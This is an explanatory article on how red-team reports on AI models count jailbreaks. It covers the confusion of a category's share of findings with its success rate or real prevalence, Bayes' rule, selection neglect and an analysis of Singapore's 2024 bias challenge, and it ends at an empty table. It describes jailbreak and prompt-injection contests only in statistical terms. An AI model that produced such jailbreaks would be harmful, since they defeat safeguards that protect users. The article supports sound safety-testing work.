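# Transposed conditionals in red-team reports: category shares among discovered jailbreaks and the risk of each category

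## How a jailbreak comes to be counted in a red-team report

Reports on the safety testing of AI models often contain a sentence such as "Fraud accounted for half of the jailbreaks found." One reader takes this as a description of the testers' list, in which, say, 50 of 100 entries concern fraud. Another takes it as a description of the model, and concludes that the next jailbreak found has a one in two chance of concerning fraud, so fraud is where the model is weakest. Only the second reading makes a claim about jailbreaks that nobody has found. Knowing how an entry gets onto the list helps to show which reading the numbers support.

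### Red teaming and the people who do it

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults before someone hostile does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) traces the idea back hundreds of years to warfare and religious institutions, and the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team stood in for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. The red team's job was to challenge an institution's assumptions by thinking like its enemy, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The practice spread to computer security, and from there to AI development.

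None of this required counting, because a single hole in a plan was reason enough to change it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), still defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, a definition that doesn't mention measuring how common they are. But in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) observe that testers traditionally used red teaming for qualitative information and now increasingly use it to produce figures, above all the fraction of attacks that succeed. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 research papers and found that 66 report such a figure.

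Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to produce output or take an action its rules forbid. NIST defines a jailbreak by its intent, so a failed attempt also qualifies, and it has a separate category for attacks hidden in an email or web page that the model reads. For counting, the useful definition requires success but includes attacks that reach the model by any route.

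Several groups of people search for jailbreaks. Developers use their own staff and hire outside specialists. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, expert teams had plenty of time, in two cases six or seven months before a model's release, while members of the public recruited online or at events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Contests draw more people. A contest that the testing company Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes and attracted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a volunteer exercise that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Bounty hunters work alone and collect a reward for each flaw a company accepts, an arrangement borrowed from software security.

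The searcher is increasingly an AI model, which writes attempts, receives a score for each and tries again. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. People still write the instructions, which range from a general request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories.

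Reports sort the discovered jailbreaks into harm categories, which are classes of forbidden output or action. Fraud and gender bias are typical, but organisers can forbid almost anything. In the exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe, testers tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide give away endings. Organisers normally choose the categories before testing starts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers only weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) and offensive hacking. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, tested for cultural bias in its first public challenge and, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), for data leaks in the latest one. Research teams often reuse an existing list of risks. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues examined, 53 did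 so, 19 used no list and only 4 proposed a new one.

### From attempt to finding

Suppose a bank hires contractors to spend a week red-teaming an AI assistant it wants to put on its website. The bank sorts harms into three categories: fraud, gender bias and malicious code. An attempt is one try at producing a jailbreak, whether or not it works. The contractors make 1,000 attempts that week, 600 aimed at fraud, 300 at gender bias and 100 at malicious code. The count already excludes any jailbreak that no contractor thought to try and any that falls outside the three categories.

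After each attempt, the contractor reads the assistant's reply and decides whether to send the exchange for judging. An attempt sent for judging is called a submission. The contractors submit 250 attempts and drop 750. Most of the dropped attempts are refusals, but in some the assistant broke the bank's rules and the contractor either didn't notice or thought the reply too weak to submit. The ratio was similar in a real contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where 464 entrants attacked 13 models through text planted in material the models read. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, about a quarter. The paper's summary says participants "submitted 272,000 attack attempts", using "submitted" for all attempts, so a reader has to check whether a total counts attempts or submissions.

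Two members of the bank's staff then judge the 250 submissions, accepting 140 and rejecting 110. In other exercises the judge is a filter that looks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the count. Wan and colleagues gave identical replies to eight automated judges. On 520 replies from one of Meta's Llama 3 models, the strictest judge counted 1.9% as successes and the most lenient 7.7%; a human annotator counted 5.0%. Part of the gap came from errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The judges also used different definitions of success, since some count any reply that does not refuse and others count only output that could plausibly do harm.

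Red-team reports also need a rule for borderline cases. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study with 20 participants, reports 52 successes, 16 failures and 14 ambiguous cases among 82 attempts. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous cases are not counted as successes and 80% if they are. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the model had taken the forbidden action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the final reply from 0 to 10, and the reply had to score above 7 on every criterion for the attempt to count as a success. They based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

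Next the bank's staff remove duplicates by treating near-identical wordings as one jailbreak, which takes out 30 and leaves 110. There is no natural unit for counting jailbreaks, and other teams count differently. Dziemian and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the attack texts. The fingerprints match only exact copies, so a text with one comma moved counts as new. They also compared only attacks on the same model with the same target behaviour, so a text that works on two models counts twice. A team that merged all attacks that use the same underlying trick would get a far shorter list from the same week's work.

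The last stage is publication. The bank holds back 10 malicious-code jailbreaks that it has not yet fixed and leaves them out of its totals, so the report contains 100 findings. A finding is a jailbreak that someone found, a judge accepted and the report includes. Organisations differ widely in what they publish. Feffer and colleagues could find published examples of the harmful behaviour in half of their six exercises. Dziemian and colleagues excluded an opening round from their results and did not make most of the attack text public. For the benchmark they built afterwards, they sampled at most nine successful attacks per model and behaviour, 2,679 in all, so category shares computed from the benchmark partly reflect that cap.

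### Finding share and success rate

The bank can now describe each harm category with two percentages. The finding share is the category's fraction of all findings. The success rate is the category's successes divided by its tries. In the table, the tries are attempts, and the successes are the submissions that the judges accepted, counted before duplicates were removed.

| Harm category | Attempts | Successes | Findings | Finding share | Success rate per attempt |
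|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | 60 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Gender bias | 300 | 45 | 30 | 30% | 15% |
| Malicious code | 100 | 35 | 20 | 20% | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 100 | 100% | 14% |

Fraud has the largest finding share and the lowest success rate. Malicious code has the smallest share, but its success rate is more than three times that of fraud. Both columns are correct. The shares have to add up to 100%, so a category's share can fall because testers found more jailbreaks in other categories, even if its success rate doesn't change.

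A success rate can also mislead, because it depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Fraud made up 130 of the bank's 250 submissions, and its success rate is 10% per attempt but 46% per submission. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

A reader also cannot work out a category's share of the discovered jailbreaks from its success rate alone. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the Gray Swan contest with the UK institute, gives an average success rate of 17.1% per user session for breaches of confidentiality. The contest produced over 62,000 successes, but the number that were breaches of confidentiality also depends on how many sessions went into that category, which cannot be determined from the 17.1%.

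### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a compact notation for the difference. If we draw one of the bank's 1,000 attempts at random, the probability that it concerns fraud is 600 out of 1,000, written P(fraud) = 0.60, and the probability that it succeeded is P(success) = 0.14.

If we draw only from the 600 slips that concern fraud, 60 of which are successes, the probability of drawing a success is the conditional probability P(success | fraud) = 60/600 = 0.10, where the bar means "given". If we instead draw only from the 140 successes, the same 60 slips concern fraud, so P(fraud | success) = 60/140, or about 0.43. The two probabilities differ because we divide the same 60 slips by a different total. In general, P(A | B) is the fraction of the B cases that are also A, and swapping A and B usually changes the value. Confusing P(A | B) with P(B | A) is called transposing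 the conditional.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

With the bank's figures, P(fraud | success) = 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.14, which is again about 0.43. For malicious code, the same calculation gives 0.35 × 0.10 / 0.14 = 0.25. The success rates, 0.10 for fraud and 0.35 for malicious code, reflect the assistant's behaviour, but they are multiplied by 0.60 and 0.10, which come from how the contractors divided their week. A different division would have produced different shares from the same assistant.

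A finding share is a conditional probability of this sort, P(category | found), calculated over the 100 findings. For fraud it is 0.50 rather than 0.43, because the bank removed duplicates and held back ten jailbreaks after the judges had finished. The reader who took the opening sentence as a description of the model was thinking of all the jailbreaks that would work on the assistant, whether or not anyone had found them. The fraction of those that concern fraud is P(fraud | jailbreak), and the bank does not have the full set of them.

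## Which conditional probability is mistaken for which

The bank has no complete list of its assistant's jailbreaks, but the mistake is easier to see in an invented case that has one. Suppose a model has 1,000 jailbreaks, of which 800 concern fraud and 200 concern weapons. (We stipulate that "all jailbreaks" is a definite set here, though it may not be for a real model.) A red team finds 40 jailbreaks in 400 attempts at fraud and 120 in 12,000 attempts at weapons. Assume that each successful attempt finds a different jailbreak and that the report includes them all, so the successes and the findings are the same 160 items.

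### Four probabilities

Of the 160 jailbreaks the red team found, 120 were in the weapons category, so P(weapons | found) is 75%. The red team can report this figure without knowing anything about the jailbreaks it missed.

The detection probability, P(found | weapons jailbreak), is the chance that the search finds a given weapons jailbreak. The red team found 120 of the model's 200 weapons jailbreaks, so this probability is 60%.

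The jailbreak share, P(weapons | jailbreak), is the fraction of all the model's jailbreaks, found or not, that concern weapons. It is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

The success rate per attempt, P(success | weapons attempt), is 120 out of 12,000, or 1%.

| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that exist | 800 | 200 |
| Attempts | 400 | 12,000 |
| Findings | 40 | 120 |
| Finding share | 25% | 75% |
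| Detection probability | 5% | 60% |
| Jailbreak share | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 1% |

Three of the weapons percentages are the same 120 divided by different totals, but the jailbreak share isn't calculated from that number. It depends on the model and on how we count jailbreaks, and it would be 20% even if the red team had done no testing.

### Two different mistakes

The red team writes in its report that 75% of the jailbreaks it found concern weapons. One reader concludes that 75% of attempted weapons jailbreaks succeed, when only 1% do. Another concludes that the red team has found 75% of all weapons jailbreaks, when it has found 60%. Both readers have transposed the conditional. The 75% is the probability that a discovered jailbreak concerns weapons. The first reader took it for the probability that an attempted weapons jailbreak succeeds, and the second took it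 for the probability that a weapons jailbreak is discovered.

A third reader concludes that three quarters of the model's jailbreaks concern weapons. The true figure is 20%, so this is also a bad mistake. Since every finding is a jailbreak, P(weapons | found) is short for P(weapons | jailbreak and found), and the reader has dropped "and found". This isn't a transposed conditional, because "weapons" is still in front of the bar.

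These errors are worth distinguishing because a reader can't detect them in the same way. If the report gives the number of attempts in each category, anyone can divide 120 by 12,000 and see that weapons attempts rarely work. Readers can't check the jailbreak share this way, because the report doesn't contain the numbers 800 and 200, and the red team doesn't know them. A reader who never confuses P(A | B) with P(B | A) can still drop the condition "found" without noticing.

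### How the finding share depends on detection

The finding share and the jailbreak share have an exact relation. Write N for the total number of jailbreaks. For each category c, write s(c) for its jailbreak share and d(c) for its detection probability. The category has N × s(c) jailbreaks, and the search finds a fraction d(c) of them, so it contributes

N × s(c) × d(c)

findings. (For a real search this is the expected number, and luck moves the actual count up or down.) Adding up over all categories gives N × D findings in total, where D is the sum of s(c) × d(c), in other words the average detection probability over all jailbreaks. Dividing the category's findings by the total gives the finding share:

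finding share of c = s(c) × d(c) / D

N cancels, and D is the same for every category, so the finding share is proportional to the jailbreak share times the detection probability. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to jailbreaks instead of attempts. In the example, D is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.16, and the finding share of weapons is 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.16 = 0.75.

With two categories it is often handier to compare them by their odds, meaning the ratio of one share to the other, because D then drops out as well:

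finding odds = jailbreak odds × ratio of detection probabilities

There is one weapons jailbreak for every four fraud jailbreaks, so the odds of weapons to fraud among all jailbreaks are 1/4. A weapons jailbreak is twelve times as likely to be found (0.60 / 0.05 = 12), so the odds among findings are 12/4 = 3, which matches the three weapons findings for every fraud finding. The rarer category is therefore the more common one among findings. Dividing the odds among findings by 12 would recover the original odds, but red teams seldom know that ratio.

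The finding share and the jailbreak share agree in every category exactly when the detection probability is the same in every category. If every category has detection probability d, then the average D is also d, the two cancel, and each finding share equals the jailbreak share. Conversely, if the shares agree in every category that has any jailbreaks, then s(c) × d(c) / D = s(c) for each one. Dividing both sides by s(c) gives d(c) = D, so these categories all have the same detection probability.

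For instance, a search that found 16% of the jailbreaks in each category would find 128 for fraud and 32 for weapons. The total would still be 160, but weapons would now make up 20% of it.

A thorough search doesn't meet this condition if it finds a larger fraction of the jailbreaks in one category than in another. A search that found every weapons jailbreak and half of the fraud ones would have found 600 of the 1,000, far more than the original 160, but weapons would still be 33% of its findings instead of 20%. Equal effort in each category doesn't guarantee that the shares match either. If the red team made 5,000 attempts in each category and 1% succeeded, it would find 50 jailbreaks of each kind, and the report would show an even split whether the model had 800 fraud jailbreaks or 80.

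With three or more categories, a single share can also be right by accident. Suppose three categories have 100 jailbreaks each and the search finds 10, 20 and 30 of them. The category with 20 findings has a third of the 60 findings and a third of the 300 jailbreaks, because its detection probability happens to equal the average. The other two shares, a sixth and a half, are wrong. So even if one category's share matches outside knowledge, the others may still be wrong.

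### From mammograms to courtrooms

Doctors and lawyers were confusing conditional probabilities long before anyone red-teamed a language model. The best-known case comes from work published in 1982, in which David Eddy asked physicians how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. In rounded figures, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 10% of those who don't.

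In an example with 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.5%. Around 95 out of 100 physicians in Eddy's informal sample said about 75%. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, uses the unrounded false-positive rate of 9.6%, which gives 7.8%, and notes that the usual answer is too high by roughly a factor of ten. The physicians' answer is close to 80%, the probability of a positive test given cancer, which is the figure someone would give if they read the conditional backwards. Psychologists call this mistake the inverse fallacy.

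Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the courtroom version the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. One of the two had talked to an experienced deputy district attorney who believed he could calculate the probability of guilt by subtraction. If the defendant shares a blood type with the perpetrator, and 10% of people have that type, then an innocent defendant would have a 10% chance of matching. The attorney concluded that the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. He had mistaken P(match | innocent) for P(innocent | match).

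They illustrated the error with an example about lawyers. Suppose all lawyers own a briefcase, as does one person in ten in the general population. By the attorney's logic, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. But non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers, so most briefcases probably belong to non-lawyers. The blood match is still evidence of guilt, but the probability of guilt also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence puts the probability at 20%, a match on a 10% blood type raises it to 71%.

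Forensic scientists call the same error the transposed conditional, after its form. Evett (1995), in *Avoiding the Transposed Conditional*, illustrates it with a cow. If an animal is a cow, the probability that it has four legs is one, but an animal with four legs is not necessarily a cow. Evett warns that the error is harder to spot in court, because attorneys often phrase their questions as transposed conditionals and the expert has to notice while speaking. *Lies Damned Lies and Expert Witnesses* (1996), published in *Mathematics Today*, treats the two names as synonyms.

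*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) argues that, to avoid the fallacy, forensic experts should report likelihood ratios and not the probability of guilt. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under guilt and under innocence. The paper concedes that lay people find these ratios hard to understand. The 12 in the weapons example is also a likelihood ratio, because it compares how probable "found" is for a weapons jailbreak and for a fraud jailbreak. A forensic expert knows the likelihood ratio and leaves the starting odds to the court, whereas the red team reports the final odds, three to one, and usually knows neither the ratio nor the starting odds.

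### Base-rate neglect

The usual explanation for the mammography answers is a different error, base-rate neglect. The base rate is how common something is before any evidence comes in, here the 1% of women who have cancer. People who ignore it act as if cancer and no cancer were equally common. The two errors are easy to confuse because both give answers that are much too high. But Mandel calculates that somebody who ignored the base rate and did everything else correctly would say 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%. Most of the physicians said 70 to 80%, which fits the inverse fallacy better.

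The weapons example can be used as a test by giving someone the jailbreak shares and the detection probabilities, then asking how likely it is that a randomly chosen finding from the 160 concerns weapons. The correct answer is 75%. Someone who mistakes the probability that a weapons jailbreak is detected for the probability that a finding concerns weapons answers 60%. Someone who neglects the base rate treats the categories as equally common and answers 0.60 / 0.65, or 92%.

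Making the base rates equal separates the two errors completely. With 500 jailbreaks in each category, the correct answer becomes 92%, so a person who neglects base rates answers correctly, while a person who reads the conditional backwards still says 60%. Mandel reports that the inverse fallacy also accounts for people's errors in experiments with equal base rates, so it can't just be base-rate neglect.

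In the mammography question, people see the base rate but fail to use it. A red-team report doesn't provide the base rate, which here is the jailbreak share itself. A reader who mistakes 75% for that share is therefore not neglecting a base rate, at least in the sense the experiments test.

Wrong answers don't always come from a single wrong step. *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* tested several proposed causes at once. Together, they explained about 30 to 45% of the variation in people's estimates, depending on the experiment, and none was enough on its own.

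### How wording and counts change the answers

How often people make the prosecutor's mistake depends heavily on how the number is worded. Thompson and Schumann had 144 undergraduates read about a liquor store robbery by a man in a ski mask. A hair in the mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half the students read that there was "only a two percent chance" of such a match if the suspect were innocent. The other half got the same information as a head count, reading that 2% of people have matching hair, which would be about 20,000 people in a city of a million. Of the 72 students who got the conditional probability, 16 put the chance of guilt at exactly 98%, compared with 3 of the 72 who got the head count.

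Counting only answers of exactly 98% is a crude way to detect a line of reasoning, but here it seems to have picked out the right people. When the experimenters asked the students who had answered 98% to explain why, a common reply was that a 2% incidence rate obviously means a 98% chance of guilt.

In a second experiment, 73 students read an argument for the prosecutor's fallacy and another for its opposite, which Thompson and Schumann call the defense attorney's fallacy. The defense attorney's fallacy is to treat a match as irrelevant because thousands of other people would match too. The prosecutor's argument convinced 21 students and the defense attorney's convinced 50. Only 4 of 146 judgments fitted the prosecutor's fallacy, while 82 left the probability of guilt unchanged by the blood test. By Bayes' rule it should have risen from 10% to 92%. Thompson and Schumann could not explain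 why the pattern differed so much from that of their first experiment, but the results show that not everyone who sees a percentage commits the inverse fallacy.

The red team found 120 weapons jailbreaks, so the model has at least that many, which is reason enough to fix them. A reader who learns that 75% isn't the jailbreak share may overcorrect and dismiss these findings.

The head count in the robbery case is an early example of what psychologists later called natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* defines these as whole-number counts, such as 10 out of 100, that keep the structure of the sample and show which groups are part of which. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the mammography question in this form. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive; 950 of the other 9,900 also test positive.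 So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, which readers can work out without Bayes' rule.

Most studies find that natural frequencies help, but they disagree about how much. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved Bayesian problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students' correct answers rose from 7% with probabilities to 45% with natural frequencies, averaged over four tasks. The largest gain is in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, where 21% of 160 gynecologists could solve the mammography problem from conditional probabilities, and 87% could after they were trained to translate the probabilities into counts themselves.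 That training is a bigger intervention than rewording a question, so the 87% isn't comparable with the 24%.

Three quarters of people still fail when they are given the counts. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck in the harder calculation. The suggested reason is that German pupils spend years on probability formulas, and some may feel that plain counting isn't proper mathematics.

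Using counts in a red-team report should help prevent transposition. "120 of 160 findings" is hard to mistake for "120 of 12,000 attempts", whereas a reader can attach "75%" or "1%" to the wrong question. Counts don't help with the dropped condition, because exposing it would require comparing 120 of 160 findings with 200 of 1,000 jailbreaks, and the red team can't report the second count.

In one experiment in *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments*, Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (1999) had participants gather their own cases to estimate the probability of a rare event under some condition. In terms of the mammography question, they could collect women by test result and see how many had cancer, or collect women by whether they had cancer and see how many had tested positive. People who sampled by the condition (the test result) gave quite accurate answers.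 Sampling by the outcome (cancer or no cancer) filled the sample with far too many cases of the rare event, and people's estimates were too high, even though the data were in natural frequencies. They had read their samples accurately but had not understood that samples collected by outcome could not directly show how likely the outcome was under the condition.

### Forgetting that the cases were selected

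Fiedler and colleagues describe something closer to the mistake of the reader who drops the condition "found". *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses a general statistical notation for this, in which S = 1 marks a case that made it into the sample. It contrasts P(X, Y | S = 1), the distribution in the sample, with P(X, Y), the distribution in the population. X is the image and Y is what a doctor wants to know from it, such as the diagnosis. If the diagnosis affects who gets into the sample, as it does when the images come from people admitted to hospital, diseases will be more or less common in the sample than in the population it is meant to represent. The paper calls this prevalence shift. The 75% has the same problem, with the harm category in place of the diagnosis and S = 1 meaning "found".

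Survivorship bias is a special case in which the missing cases didn't survive to be counted. *On Weighted Distributions and Applications* (2020) gives an example from archaeology. The statistician C. R. Rao noticed that large skulls are more likely than small ones to break during burial and recovery. Only whole skulls can be measured for volume, so the average measured volume is lower than the average for the population that was buried.

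An example with invented numbers shows how survivorship bias differs from transposition. A cemetery holds 100 large skulls and 100 small ones. Archaeologists recover 40 of the large and 80 of the small ones whole, so two thirds of the whole skulls are small. Concluding that two thirds of the dead had small skulls is survivorship bias. It drops the condition "survived", just as the reader of the report dropped "found". Someone transposes the conditional if they instead conclude that a small skull has a two in three chance of surviving, when the chance is actually 80%.

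The algebra is also the same, since the share of small skulls among the whole ones is proportional to their share in the cemetery times their chance of surviving whole. *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (Rao, 1984) treats distributions of this form, where the chance of recording a case depends on its value. In practice, the weights have different sources. Soil and shovels broke the skulls by accident, whereas the jailbreaks missing from a red-team report still work, and their absence depends partly on where the organisers chose to send people.

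*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports an experiment on whether people allow for selection when they know about it. The participants' position was close to that of someone reading a table of findings. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed the participant every red one but, on average, only one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many red balls were in the urn, and could win 10 euros for a correct guess.

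The detection probability is 100% for a red ball and 10% for a blue one. With 40 red balls in the urn, by the proportionality result, red will make up about 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.06), or 87%, of the display. Even the urn with 10 red balls will show slightly more red than blue. So anyone who assumes the display has the same proportions as the urn will usually guess 60, whichever urn they have.

López-Pérez and colleagues ran the experiment in three versions with 62 students each. Students who knew the exact rule for showing balls guessed 60 in 31.3% of rounds, close to the true frequency of one in three. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60 in 53.1% of rounds, and students who were told nothing about hidden draws did so in 56.6%. The difference between these last two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

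The students didn't grow suspicious either, though many of them saw almost nothing but red balls, round after round, and knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Their confidence still rose and was as high as that of the students who knew the rule, even if they had a background in statistics.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that people don't always correct for selection, even when they know how it works. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Everyone knew this rule, having passed a test on it before starting.

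In one task, a participant who followed the first number would see 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. Both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a good guess for each is 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers is 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the computer showed a 70 for each hidden number, and the median answer was 110, even though this group had no more information than the others.

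Participants were split in a way that the median of 120 doesn't show. Across the main experiment and two variants, about 60% either allowed correctly for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't reduce the neglect, but an on-screen reminder of the hidden numbers cut it by about half. Making the arithmetic harder, without making the hidden numbers any harder to infer, increased the neglect. Enke concludes that many people don't think of the missing numbers in the first place.

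A reminder helped participants in Enke's experiment, but a similar hint had no effect in the experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues. This is probably because Enke's participants already knew the rule, so once they thought of the hidden numbers, they could work out how to account for them. The students who had been told only that some balls were hidden couldn't use that to improve their guesses. López-Pérez and colleagues think such people may well suspect a bias but ignore it because they can't calculate its effect.

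Professional experience offers little protection either. In Fiedler and Plessner (2004), 40 coaches from various team sports greatly overrated a footballer when judging him from a biased set of observations. Making them aware of the sampling problem helped them correct their judgment. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) attributes the general difficulty to people's inability to see the constraints a sampling method imposes, which lets the sample's bias carry over into their conclusions. *Metacognitive Myopia* adds that people are often very good at reading what is in the sample.

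None of these experiments used red-team reports, and security specialists may do better than students guessing the contents of urns. Still, the experiments give some reason to doubt that the usual warning, that the findings may not be representative, is enough. Readers given that warning are like the students who knew only that some balls were hidden. The students who guessed well knew that the computer showed every red ball and a tenth of the blue ones. The corresponding figures for the invented red team are 60% and 5%, and a real red team would have to estimate them.

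## A published case: the Singapore challenge of 2024

IMDA held its first public challenge in Singapore in November 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives each category's share of the findings and its number of submissions, so readers can compare the shares with success rates.

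### How the challenge worked

Nine countries sent teams: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. IMDA counts 54 experts, most of them in language or culture rather than AI. *Event Report* (Yap and Tsukiji, 2024), written by two members of Japan's team, says that each country sent five people to attack the models and one to judge the results, so there were 45 attackers. That fits IMDA's figure of about 30 successes per person, which is the total of 1,335 divided by 45.

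To help choose the harm categories, the teams discussed nine kinds of bias in two online workshops, and each country voted for its top three concerns. The organisers settled on five: gender; geography and national identity; race, religion and ethnicity; socio-economic status; and "unique challenges", an open category for biases particular to one country, such as caste in India. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, and neither got its own category, so the published shares can't show how the models treat disabled people.

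The testers worked on Meta's Llama, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country had three of the four models, under code names. Testers had two sessions of two hours, the first in English and the second in the country's own language. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would and to avoid hacking tricks, an approach it calls benign prompting. A tester who thought a model had shown bias flagged the conversation and gave a reason. In one accepted case from Singapore, the model wrote a prison dialogue in which the gambler had a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one.

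A flagged conversation is what this report calls a submission. IMDA staff judged the English submissions, and each country's annotator judged those in that country's language. Together they received 2,209 submissions and accepted 1,335. IMDA does not mention removing duplicates, and the accepted submissions in its tables add up to 1,335, so successes and findings are the same here.

Testers earned three points for a success that took one prompt, two points for two prompts, one for three and nothing for four or more. They also earned bonuses:

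- five points for successes in four of the five categories;
- five points for every five successes within one category;
- ten points for every ten unique successes by a team.

Testers could collect each bonus repeatedly. Leaving uniqueness aside, 25 single-prompt successes in one category would earn 75 points plus 25 in bonuses, or 100. The same number spread evenly over the five categories would earn 130, because they would also earn the coverage bonus six times. (These totals are calculated from the rules; IMDA gives no such example.) The scheme suited the organisers, who wanted varied material for building automated tests. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom worked on the challenge, describe coverage of all the ways a system can do harm as the main aim of red teaming. But rewarding coverage of the categories also pulls their shares closer together, whatever the models are like.

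### The shares follow the submissions

IMDA reports that gender bias made up the largest share of the findings, at 26.1%, and the unique challenges category the smallest, at 9.5%. It published success rates for English and for the regional languages separately. The combined success rates and submission shares in this table are this reference's calculations from IMDA's counts, as are all the tests, intervals and what-if figures in the rest of the section.

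| Harm category | Submissions | Findings | Share of submissions | Finding share | Success rate per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 570 | 348 | 25.8% | 26.1% | 61.1% |
| Race, religion, ethnicity | 505 | 305 | 22.9% | 22.8% | 60.4% |
| Geography, national identity | 510 | 302 | 23.1% | 22.6% | 59.2% |
| Socio-economic | 426 | 253 | 19.3% | 19.0% | 59.4% |
| Unique challenges | 198 | 127 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 64.1% |
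| All | 2,209 | 1,335 | 100% | 100% | 60.4% |

The category with the smallest share of findings has the highest success rate. Gender has 2.7 times as many findings as the unique challenges category because it has 2.9 times as many submissions and a slightly lower success rate. All five success rates are close to the overall 60.4%, so each category's rate nearly cancels with the overall rate in Bayes' rule, and the finding shares are close to the submission shares. If every category had received the same number of submissions and kept its own success rate, each would have had between 19.5% and 21.1% of the findings.

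A chi-square test shows whether the success rates differ by more than chance would explain. If every category had the overall rate, we would expect 344.5 successes for gender and 119.7 for unique challenges, against the actual 348 and 127. The test squares each gap, scales it by the variation expected by chance, and adds the results across the five categories, giving about 1.7 on 4 degrees of freedom. Equal rates would give a total at least that large 78% of the time, so the data provide no evidence that the rates differ.

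They don't prove that the rates are equal either. The success rate for unique challenges is 3 percentage points higher than the rate for gender, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher.

Both calculations treat the 2,209 submissions as independent, but they came from 45 people, about 49 each. Someone who finds a wording that works is likely to use it again, and one annotator's habits affect a whole team's results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a standard correction for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The correction grows with the correlation within groups, from no change when results are unrelated to counting each group as a single observation when they are perfectly correlated.

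IMDA did not publish results by participant, so outsiders can't apply the correction, but they can roughly estimate its effect. Suppose each tester had kept to one category, and any two results from the same tester had a correlation of 0.05. The variance would then be 1 + 48 × 0.05 = 3.4 times what the test assumes, and the chi-square would fall from 1.7 to about 0.5. This would further weaken the evidence for a difference and widen the interval for the difference between two categories. The correction would be smaller if testers worked in several categories, as the bonuses encouraged, because a skilled tester raises the success rate in all of them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also shows through simulations that intervals based on this kind of correction can fail on small clustered data sets.

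The combined rates also hide a reversal between the two sessions. These are IMDA's own figures:

| Harm category | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
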